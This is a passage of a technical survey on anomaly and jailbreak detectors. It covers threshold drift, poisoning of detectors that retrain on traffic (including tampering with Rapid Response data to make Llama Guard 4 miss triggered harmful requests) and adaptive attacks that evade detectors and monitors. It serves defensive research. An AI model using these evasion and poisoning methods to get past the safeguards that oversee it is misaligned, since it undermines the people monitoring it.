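Averaging over the whole prompt avoids that problem but can hide a short attack, as it does in a perplexity filter. A probe that averaged this way flagged 0.5 percent of long harmless prompts but missed 99 percent of attacks in long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts and missed 3 percent of the attacks.

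Attacks change too. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. A classifier trained on the first month initially missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 percent.

If only the normal scores have shifted, the defender can recalculate the threshold from recent traffic. Nobody has to label the prompts, as long as attacks are much rarer than the false alarms the defender allows. In the opening example, attacks make up 0.01 percent of prompts, so they would hardly affect a threshold meant to flag 1 percent. If the score no longer separates attacks from normal use, a new threshold won't fix that, and the defender has to update the reference data or retrain the detector.

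Retraining usually needs labels. Piet and colleagues avoided most of the human labelling by having the classifier label each week's prompts and then retraining it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as with human labels, compared with 95.8 percent without retraining. But people had to label the first month's prompts. When they labelled only one week's, the self-trained classifier caught 97.5 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0 percent caught without retraining. The method relies on jailbreaks changing slowly, since a classifier that doesn't recognise a new attack will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

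Network security has the same difficulty. *CAShift* (2025) reports that changes in normal activity weakened detectors that search cloud-computing logs for attacks. Retraining on newer logs gave the best results, but it made some autoencoders worse, apparently because they adapted too closely to the new data. Results also depended on how many logs people labelled and which ones. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a method that reduces the labelling work. The method compares the spread of the detector's scores on old and new traffic. When the two differ, it picks a small representative sample of traffic, labels it automatically and retrains the detector on it.

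### The cost of human review

If a person needs three minutes to judge each flagged prompt, the 10,039 flags in the opening example take about 500 hours to review. That would occupy 63 people for a day, and they would find only 40 of the 100 attacks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead of responding to each alarm immediately.

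The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In choosing theirs, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are so rare. But they weighted false alarms on harmless questions about computer security less heavily than missed attacks. A security teacher who uses such a system will therefore probably get more refusals than other customers.

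An overall rate can hide such differences between users. One of Gao's monitors raised two false alarms in 75 cases, or 2.7 percent. Both were among the 14 cases involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was therefore 14 percent.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggested running a fast detector before a more accurate one to save computing time. This also reduces the problem of false alarms. The first detector can raise many of them, because a flag leads only to a second check. Suppose it flags 55,000 of a million prompts, including 90 of the 100 attacks. Attacks are then about 16 times more common among the prompts that reach the second detector than in the original traffic, so a given false-positive rate produces far fewer false alarms for each attack caught.

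*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on a system of this kind that Anthropic ran on real traffic to one of its Claude models for a month from December 2025. A linear probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system used the two scores together to refuse 0.05 percent of all traffic. At a million prompts a day, that would be 500 refusals a day. These refusals include any real attacks that the system caught, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.05 percent. The number of attacks that got through can't be determined from the refusal rate.

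## Corrupting the data a detector learns from

Many operators retrain their detectors on recent traffic because normal use changes over time, and an attacker can send some of that traffic. Even if a detector learns only from items it accepted as normal, an attacker can corrupt it by sending items that are slightly unusual but still accepted. Each one slightly shifts what the detector treats as normal, so the next can be a little stranger. Eventually the detector accepts an attack that it would have flagged at the start.

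In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of data corruption on traffic records from a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector described normal traffic with four principal components and flagged traffic that those components didn't explain. On clean data, it missed 4 percent of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. The researchers then simulated one compromised site that added traffic before such an attack. When the links along the attacked route carried 10 percent more traffic for a week, the miss rate rose to 24 percent. When the volume grew by only 5 percent a week for three weeks, the attack had a 50 percent chance of going undetected.

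### A centre, a radius and an update rule

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how fast an attacker can shift a simple detector. The detector's centre c is the mean of n reference vectors, and it flags an input x if ‖x − c‖ exceeds a fixed radius r. If the detector accepts x, it uses x to update the centre. The attacker can add inputs but can't alter old ones, and succeeds when the centre has moved close enough to the attack input for the detector to accept it.

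One update rule keeps the window at a fixed size of n. In its simplest form, each new point takes over 1/n of the average:

c_new = c + (1/n)(x − c)

An accepted point lies at most r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n. It achieves this when it lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack. The maximum step never changes, so moving the centre by D radii takes

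i = nD

accepted points. The alternative is a running mean of all the data ever accepted. The k-th new point is then one of n + k, and moves the centre by at most r/(n + k). Adding up these shrinking steps gives a total of at most r ln(1 + i/n) after i points, so the attacker needs

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The number of points an attacker needs grows linearly with distance if the detector uses a fixed window, and exponentially if it uses a running mean. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 reference points and the attack lies four radii from the centre. The centre has to move three radii for the detector to accept the attack, which takes 3,000 points with a fixed window and at least 19,086 with a running mean.

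| Distance the centre must move | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, running mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | at least 198 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,719 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | at least 19,086 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | at least 147,414 |

Nelson and Joseph had already found the exponential growth in 2006, but it is less reassuring than it seemed. A running mean is hard for an attacker to move because it has almost stopped learning. After 19,000 extra points, each new one counts for about one part in 20,000, whether it comes from an attacker or an honest user, so the detector can't follow real changes either. The first row of the table also shows that the running mean gives little protection against an attack that starts just outside the normal region.

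Kloft and Laskov looked at other ways to keep the window at a fixed size. Removing the oldest point or a random one still gives linear growth. Growth was also linear in simulations of removing the old point nearest to the new one, a rule that seemed safer because it should preserve the variety of the reference data. In the simulations with many features, the centre moved faster under this rule than under the simplest one.

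### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

So far, every new point has come from the attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, and that the ordinary points have their average at the original centre. Once the centre has moved D radii, each attack point pushes it up to 1/n radii further, and each ordinary point pulls it back by D/n on average. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. However long the attack lasts, the expected shift is therefore at most

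ν/(1 − ν)

radii. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii, and one with 20 percent can move it by 0.25. Moving it three radii, as in the example, would take at least 75 percent.

This bound assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point. In practice, as the centre moves, some ordinary points fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cut-off: if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α, the system returns to an earlier safe state. The bound becomes

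(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. Both bounds also assume that the average of normal traffic doesn't change, which is awkward because drift is the main reason for updating the detector.

The researchers tested the analysis on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and on 20 real exploits, which are inputs that take control of a vulnerable server. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. An attacker with full control of the updates had to replace only 2 to 35 percent of a 250-request window before the detector accepted an exploit.

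The attacks succeeded quickly because the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal region. According to the formula, an attacker who controls only part of the traffic would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of it, depending on the exploit. Simulations closely matched these predictions. For the farthest exploit, with a predicted minimum of 15.2 percent, poisoning failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16. For the nearest, with a predicted minimum of 5.5 percent, it failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6.

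On a service with a million requests a day, 5.5 percent is 55,000 requests, which an operator might notice. This protection disappears if the detector keeps a separate profile for each user, as in Denning's 1986 model, because each user supplies all the data for their own profile.

### More flexible detectors

Detectors with more complicated normal regions are vulnerable too. Bhargava (2019) studied three of them in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*. DBSCAN, a clustering method, links points that have enough close neighbours and treats points outside every cluster as anomalies, so an attacker can add points that extend a cluster towards the attack. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so an attacker can add points that make the two look similar. Added points can also move the boundary of a one-class support vector machine.

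For each method, Bhargava estimated the smallest number of poisoned points an attacker would need, then checked the estimates on standard data sets on topics such as network intrusions and credit cards. A defender can use such an estimate to decide whether a detector is robust enough before relying on it. Bhargava also developed ways to detect the poisoning from the change it causes in the data. These defenses worked but made the anomaly detectors less accurate.

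A small amount of poisoned data can corrupt some clustering methods. Single-linkage clustering joins two clusters if their closest members are near enough. If the limit is 1, the values 0 and 1 form one cluster and 5 and 6 another, but adding 2, 3 and 4 merges them all. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection Using Centroid-based Clustering* (Anindya and Kantarcioglu, 2018) mentions two demonstrations by other researchers. In one, a few points that were not especially unusual merged a cluster of attacks with a cluster of normal data. In the other, a very small share of poisoned data disrupted Malheur, a tool that uses single linkage to group malware by behaviour.

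*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that an autoencoder monitoring a small water-treatment plant resisted poisoning in all ten relevant attacks. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) revised that conclusion. It assumed an attacker who controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, which retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm. When the autoencoder processed two readings at a time, this attacker could poison it to accept any of the seven attacks tested.

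Longer sequences made the attacks harder. In one attack, a false water level causes the plant to overfill a tank. With a strict threshold and sequences of ten or more readings, neither of the researchers' poisoning methods could make the detector accept this attack within 300 rounds. On artificial signals, large attacks often needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained. An operator would therefore have time to notice, and natural changes in the system might undo the poisoning.

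### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a frozen reference set, which the defender checks once and never updates from live traffic. An attacker can't shift it, but it goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which drift at the water-treatment plant made a detector trained on old data useless.

A change to the protected model can have the same effect even if users behave as before. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that small updates to the model that computes feature vectors can break a toxicity classifier that uses those vectors, without any visible warning. It recommends retraining the classifier after every update and warns against relying on the classifier's confidence scores to detect the failure. A defender with a frozen set should therefore store the original inputs as well as their feature vectors, so that the updated model can compute new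 vectors from them.

Vetting lets the detector keep learning, but people can rarely check everything. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, modelled a company that receives thousands of new programs a month and inspects the 500 that its drift detector ranks as most unusual. Malware gets through only if the classifier misclassifies it as harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among those 500. In their poisoning test, a reviewer labelled every new training example correctly, but the attacker could still plant a backdoor by submitting harmless programs with small changes.

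Adding more poisoned programs did not always help the attacker. CADE, one of the drift detectors, uses an autoencoder and measures a program's distance to the centre of each class. As the number of poisoned programs grew, the autoencoder had to keep more of them distinct to reconstruct them, and it moved programs with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless class. The attack's success rate could therefore fall. Larger changes to the malware could also make it stand out. A defender can't rely on either effect, because an attacker could poison fewer programs or make smaller changes.

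Automatic vetting also has weaknesses. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes scattered poisoned points, which an outlier filter may catch, from coordinated ones that resemble a real change in the data and pass the filter. Coordinated points can cause a false report of drift or prevent the system from adapting to real drift. A language model used as the reviewer may be compromised too. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), Karlsen and Eilertsen trained two small models on poisoned data so that the models consistently dismissed genuine security alerts about one chosen user.

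Kloft and Laskov's bound is a reason to limit how much of the training data any one source can supply. If no account may supply more than 0.1 percent of an update, an attacker who needs 5.5 percent must have at least 55 accounts. An organised group may easily get that many, since the distillation campaigns Anthropic described used thousands of accounts. The limit also gives less weight to honest customers who use the service heavily, so the detector may raise more false alarms on their traffic.

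Kloft and Laskov suggest combining the false-alarm cut-off with a delay. Holding new data for a period such as 24 hours gives the operator time to estimate the false-positive rate before using the data. A cut-off that is too strict will stop updates almost permanently, but in their tests a cut-off of 0.5 percent did not disturb normal operation.

Robust estimates reduce the influence of unusual points. Rubinstein and colleagues had found that using more principal components did not protect their network detector. In *Antidote* (2009), they replaced the standard calculation with a robust one, which resisted the poisoning much better. As in FLAME, though, the estimate may also ignore honest users with unusual data.

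Kravchik and colleagues also ran two autoencoders in parallel, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and raised an alarm if either did. To get one simulated attack accepted, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both. But the operator has to run two detectors and handle the false alarms from each. Using longer sequences in a single detector reduced the F1 score on the full set of attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40 readings.

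### Detectors that retrain on the prompts they flag

The detectors above learn from the inputs they accept. Some jailbreak detectors, including AdaptiveGuard, learn from the inputs they flag, and others learn from jailbreaks that the company running them discovers later. In a method called Rapid Response, a language model writes variations of each newly discovered jailbreak, and the company retrains its classifier on them. Anthropic has adopted this method in its safeguards. The method lets a classifier learn a new kind of attack from a few examples, but it also multiplies the influence of anyone who can supply those examples.

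*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk on Llama Guard 4, Meta's screening model. The attacker could change only the jailbreaks and had no access to the normal prompts or the labels. Tampering with 18 of 900 collected jailbreaks poisoned about 1 percent of the training data. In the worst cases, the retrained model flagged every harmless prompt of a kind the attacker had chosen, such as multiple-choice questions. Poisoning could also make the model miss most harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger.

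One percent is well below the shares that Kloft and Laskov calculated, but their bound applies to a detector with a single centre, which each accepted point can shift only slightly. A neural network can learn a narrow association from a few dozen examples and otherwise behave much as before. An attacker may also find it easier to supply 2 percent of newly discovered jailbreaks than 5.5 percent of all traffic, because there are far fewer new jailbreaks.

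The damage can be hard to see in an overall false-alarm rate. When Huang and colleagues targeted individual academic subjects, the model flagged an average of 77.8 percent of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 4.7 percent on other subjects. If the targeted subject made up 1 percent of traffic, those questions would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate. A frozen test set can expose the problem only if it includes enough questions on that subject.

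Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. In the first, a language model checked each jailbreak before the system used it. It missed 10.3 percent of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. Cleaning the flagged jailbreaks often left traces of the tampering or deleted the whole text. In the second, the variations were written by a model trained to ignore malicious instructions. In the one case they tested, this reduced false alarms on the targeted subject from 98 percent to zero. They expect attackers who adapt to these defences to do better.

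They conclude that such a system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist tampering all at once. Their experiments suggest that these aims conflict but don't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Slower updates would give the company time to check where the new jailbreaks came from and to test the retrained classifier on a wide range of harmless prompts before deploying it.

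## Attackers who know the detector

Many detectors that catch nearly every attack from an oblivious attacker catch almost none from an attacker who knows how they work. If the attacker can compute or approximate the score, it becomes one more condition for the attack to satisfy. Without a detector, an adversarial example x′ has to stay within some distance ε of a natural input x and change the classifier's answer. With a detector, its score must also stay at or below the threshold:

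‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, C(x′) ≠ C(x) and s(x′) ≤ τ

The last condition rules out some inputs, but the defender can't make it very strict. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5 percent accepts 95 percent of normal inputs, including many odd ones, so the attacker still has many inputs to choose from.

Suppose an input has two features, both 0, and the classifier's answer changes once their sum reaches 2. The smallest change that changes the answer raises each feature to 1, a distance of 1.41. A detector that flags any input whose second feature exceeds 0.5 catches this attack every time. An attacker who knows the rule can instead raise the first feature to 1.5 and the second to 0.5, a distance of 1.58. This change is 12 percent larger, and the detector never flags it.

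### Ten detectors in 2017

In the founding study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against attackers with each of the three levels of knowledge. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Every detector failed, so detection rates would have been of little use for comparing them. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the average distance between a natural image and its adversarial version with and without each detector.

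| Detector | Data | Change needed without it | Change needed with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Second classifier that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Second classifier that examines an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Variation when parts of the network are randomly switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
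| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 2.05 is like changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by about 0.07, and 3.81 is like changing each by about 0.14, at which point people begin to notice something wrong with the image. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images looked the same as the originals whichever detector was attacked. Random switching-off raised the distance needed there about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still couldn't see the change.

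These figures may overstate a detector's value, because a better attack might need to change the images less. The random switching-off detector still caught 60 percent of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which made it look fairly robust. A second attack, better suited to this detector, succeeded 98 percent of the time.

### Attacks prepared on a similar model

Carlini and Wagner tested attackers with limited knowledge by training the defender's model on half of the training data and the attacker's substitute on the other half. Against an MNIST model with no detector, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time with an average change of 5.1. Against the model with an extra class for adversarial images, it succeeded equally often with an average change of 5.3. Lack of access to the model therefore made the attack much harder, raising the average change from 2.05 to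 5.1, while the detector raised it by only another 4 percent.

The results were similar for other detectors. When the attacker had access to the classifier but not the inner-layer detector, 84 percent of the images that passed a substitute detector also passed the real one. This rose to 98 percent when the attacker increased the change to the images by a further 28 percent. An attacker with 5 percent of the training data could evade a kernel density detector built from the other 95 percent, with no extra change to the images.

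The kernel-density result suggests why substitutes work. The detector estimates how normal images are distributed, and anyone with another sample of normal images can make much the same estimate. Trained detectors also tend to learn similar rules when they have the same task and similar data. Similar design also helps attacks transfer. In *RAID* (2025), a test of detectors of AI-generated images, attacks made for one detector worked mainly on others from the same family of networks.

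In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) caution that attacks prepared on a substitute model are often weak. Two networks with the same design can differ a great deal internally, and the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Carlini and Wagner's success rates from 2017 were higher, probably in part because they let the change to the input grow as large as necessary, while many later tests set a strict limit. The failure of an attack prepared on a substitute is therefore poor evidence that a detector is robust.

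### Thirteen defences in 2020

The results from 2017 changed how researchers tested their defences. They tested almost no new defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, and they found stronger attacks on every one. The designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

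Five of the thirteen could reject suspicious inputs, and four of those five offered almost no protection:

| What the detector checks | Outcome of the new test |
|---|---|
| Whether random noise shifts the class scores of an image | Detection on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 71% to 0% |
| Whether noise changes the answer, and how many steps it takes to make the image adversarial | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, with no attacks detected |
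| Whether a classifier's output probabilities are unusual for the class | Every attack on CIFAR-10 passed |
| Whether the transcript of part of a recording matches the transcript of the whole | Every attack passed, and the median change to the sound rose from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 |

The fifth defence kept some of its robustness. It uses one detector for each class, trained on adversarial images. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it had reportedly withstood attacks on 55 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and the new attack reduced this to 37 percent. A version with a separate classifier fell from 30 to 11 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right, but the original attack was partly optimized for goals that did not help it get past the defence. A classifier trained on adversarial images can do better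 than 37 percent without any detector.

### Combining detectors

A defender might combine several detectors when no single one is enough, and reject an input that any of them flags. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three detectors: a second classifier that examines the image, another that examines an inner layer, and kernel density. On CIFAR-10, deceiving the unprotected classifier took an average change of 0.11. Deceiving it and passing all three detectors took an average of 0.18, about 60 percent more, but people still could not see the change.

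They also made images to pass one detector and counted how many passed the others:

| Images made to pass | Passed the image classifier | Passed the inner-layer classifier | Passed kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Kernel density added very little to the other two detectors. In the bottom row, about four in five images that passed kernel density failed each of the other detectors, but this result applies only to an attacker who aims at one detector and ignores the rest. An attacker who aimed at all three needed only the 0.18.

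Combinations whose parts were meant to complement each other did little better. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On MNIST, He and colleagues had to change the image 23 percent more to evade the combination than to defeat colour reduction, its stronger part. On CIFAR-10 they needed less change. A group of specialist classifiers, each trained on some of the classes, raised the change needed by 6 percent. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three groups of classifiers that vote or pool their outputs, and brought the accuracy of each below 5 percent.

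*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which concerns malicious instructions in prompts, still argues for combining detectors if they rely on independent mechanisms. It recommends signals that an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a piece of text came from. The detectors in the 2017 test all examined the same image, which the attacker controlled completely, so those results don't show whether combining independent detectors works. Adding detectors also causes more false alarms.

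### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, directly attacked four familiar kinds of detector. The first uses the classifier's top probability, and the second uses energy, a score computed from the classifier's outputs for all classes. The third uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, and the fourth classifies inner-layer activations. They compared these with their own detector, a second network called a verifier. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and they train it to recover the true class of images made to deceive both networks. The verifier flags an image if it assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

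The table shows the share of successful attacks that passed each detector, at false-positive rates of about 5 percent. STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacks in every row but the last limit how much any one pixel can change.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
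| Classifier of activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, attack that limits Euclidean distance | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so nearly every adversarial image looked more normal to it than nearly every natural one. A defender could flag images that look too normal, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an average score.

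The verifier's advantage came from training on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out that training in one CIFAR-10 run, the share of attacks that passed rose from 53.8 to 99.8 percent. The protection extended to two attacks not used in training, but both limited changes to the input in the same way as the training attack. On two of the three data sets, the verifier missed nearly all attacks that limited Euclidean distance instead. It also detected fewer attacks at stricter thresholds, catching 22 to 29 percent of the kind used in training when the false-positive rate was 1 percent.

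An earlier detector by the same researchers, *GraphRectify* (2026), examines how features from different layers relate and can be moved to another classifier with a little retraining. Its average AUROC was 0.877 against four attacks that accounted for the detector and cut the classifier's accuracy from 85 to 9 percent. The researchers call for stronger adaptive tests. USAD, a statistical test by Zhou and colleagues, held up well against their own adaptive attack when a batch contained at least 20 images.

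Attackers have also evaded monitors that read the internal activations of language models.

### The case for detectors despite evasion

In practice, few attackers have a copy of the detector, and some, like those behind the altered phishing pages, use only crude methods. A detector that stops only careless attackers is still useful if most attackers are careless, and it may lead some of the others to choose an easier target. It is less useful where attackers are skilled and have much to gain, or where one success can cause serious harm.

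To evade kernel density detection on MNIST, attackers also had to make larger changes to the images, and these began to show. That matters if a person will see the image, but much less if only a machine will process it.

Even a detector that misses many attacks can stop an attacker who has to guess. Suppose each attempt has a 57 percent chance of passing, as with the verifier on CIFAR-10, and the service closes an account at the first detection. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row pass is about 6 percent. An attacker with a copy of the detector can avoid detection by testing images privately and submitting only those that pass. Keeping the detector secret is therefore valuable, but it is difficult. A service that rejects flagged inputs reveals a little about the detector with every answer, and the attacker may already have enough normal data to build a substitute.

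Randomness can also make a detector harder for an attacker to predict. Of the ten detectors they tested, Carlini and Wagner considered random switching-off the only one that was not completely broken, and the most promising direction for future work. They found that it made an attack with full knowledge almost as hard as an attack through a substitute. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues found that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it. Their attack on the speech detector worked even though the detector chose at random how much of the recording to check. Randomness can also make a system unreliable. One randomised classifier in their study misclassified 5 to 10 percent of ordinary images on any one try, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier made a mistake.

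Logging gives the defender more evidence over time. In Zhou and colleagues' adaptive test, increasing the batch from 10 to 50 images raised the detection rate from 19 to 61 percent using the spread of features, and from 39 to 91 percent using the response to noise. An attack that is missed at first may therefore be detected once enough similar queries have accumulated, though it may have done its damage by then. The result is also limited to batches that contained only adversarial images.

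### What a credible test includes

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the designer has completely specified the defence. They compare such an attack to the final test of a trained model on fresh data. If the designer then changes the defence, the old result no longer counts, and the new version needs a new attack.

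Testing a new detector only with attacks that defeated earlier ones is not enough to show that it is robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, and they conclude that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Some simple checks can still reveal a poor test. An attack that can change the input without limit should always succeed eventually, an adaptive attack should do clearly better than an oblivious one, and more steps should not make an attack weaker.

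*GraphRectify* does not clearly pass the last of these checks. Its AUROC was 0.836 against the one-step FGSM attack, but 0.874 to 0.912 against three multi-step attacks. This may be because the multi-step attacks optimize mostly for fooling the classifier and too little for evading the detector.

The test should also count an attack as successful only if it both deceives the classifier and passes the detector. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) call this joint success in *A Few Large Shifts*. If an attack deceives the classifier on 90 percent of images and 60 percent of those pass the detector, joint success is 54 percent. When researchers try several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend keeping the best one for each image. Two attacks that each succeed on a different half of the images would together succeed on all of them.

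Carlini and Wagner ask for the true-positive and false-positive rates, preferably including the true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Accuracy alone can make a useless detector look effective. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify was correct about 71 percent of the time. If half the images were adversarial, it could have caught 42 percent of attacks with no false alarms, or caught all of them while flagging 58 percent of normal images.

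A test of a detector should cover more than one data set and more than one kind of change. Kernel density helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and the verifier usually failed when the attack limited the change differently. Outsiders should also be able to repeat the test, because designers have often missed attacks that others found later. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the designers had not released the code. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they tested.

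## Whether detection can be guaranteed

Conformal p-values can guarantee a limit on false alarms, but they can't guarantee that a detector will catch an attack. Testing can't guarantee that either, because a later attacker may find an attack the testers missed. Some researchers have therefore looked for mathematical proofs that detection must succeed or that it is impossible.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting small changes to an image is almost as hard as classifying the altered image correctly, though many designers of detectors had assumed it was easier. From a detector that withstands changes of size ε, one can build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, but that classifier may take far too long to run.

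### Two kinds of robust risk

The theorem compares two error rates. Let x be a normal image, y its true class, and d(x, x̂) the distance between x and an altered image x̂. The robust risk of a classifier f is the share of normal images for which a wrong answer exists within distance ε:

R(ε) = P(some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y)

For detection, Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system, g, which either names a class or rejects the input. Its robust risk with detection is

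R_det(ε) = P(g(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gets a wrong class from g)

Rejecting an altered image counts as a success, but the system must still accept the original, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would be perfect. Both rates describe the worst case, so an image counts as a failure if even one x̂ goes undetected, even if no attacker has found it yet.

### Building a classifier from a detector

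Suppose g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g names a class, give that class as the answer.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and give its class.
3. If there is no such input, pick a class at random.

To see why this works, take an image x on which g is robust up to distance ε, and let an attacker move it to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If g accepts x̂, it names the right class, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search is sure to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find a different input, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that input can be from x:

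d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So g gives x′ the right class too. The new classifier can fail only on images where g was not robust, so its robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. It also makes no more mistakes on normal images than g does.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose a cat is at 0, and g outputs "cat" up to 2, rejects everything from 2 to 8, and outputs "dog" from 9 onwards. With ε = 8, the search covers 4 units on each side of the input. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the search runs from 0 to 8 and finds only "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and may return "dog".

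### Error-correcting codes and the converse

A similar rule applies to sending data over noisy lines. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits of 000, the receiver gets something like 001 or 011, which is neither message, and knows that an error has occurred. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects a single error, since 001 is closer to 000, but fails after two, since 011 is closer to 111. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In Tramèr's construction, normal images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's change corresponds to noise.

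The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepts an altered image x̂ at distance ε from x. Under the usual measures of distance between images, some point lies halfway between the two. The classifier gives that point the same class as x̂, because the detector accepted x̂, and the same class as x, because the classifier is robust around x. The answer for x̂ is therefore correct.

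The new detector rejects every normal image that the classifier doesn't classify robustly, so its accuracy on normal images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier is robust on 79 percent of images, the detector could reject about a fifth of ordinary traffic.

### Claims that imply a breakthrough

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with a hypothetical designer who claims that a detector for CIFAR-10 is robust on 90 percent of images when each pixel can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. If the claim is true, the theorem implies that there is a classifier that is robust on 90 percent of images against changes of up to 4 steps. The best such classifier trained without extra data, published in 2021, was robust on about 79 percent. Readers would have been suspicious of a classifier that jumped to 90 percent, so they should be equally suspicious of the detector.

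He then applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where designers had not reported the robust risk with detection, he estimated it from their other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on normal images)

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows six of those 12, all from research groups whose detectors appeared in earlier sections.

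| Detector | Data | Largest change | Implied robust accuracy at half that change | Best classifier at half that change |
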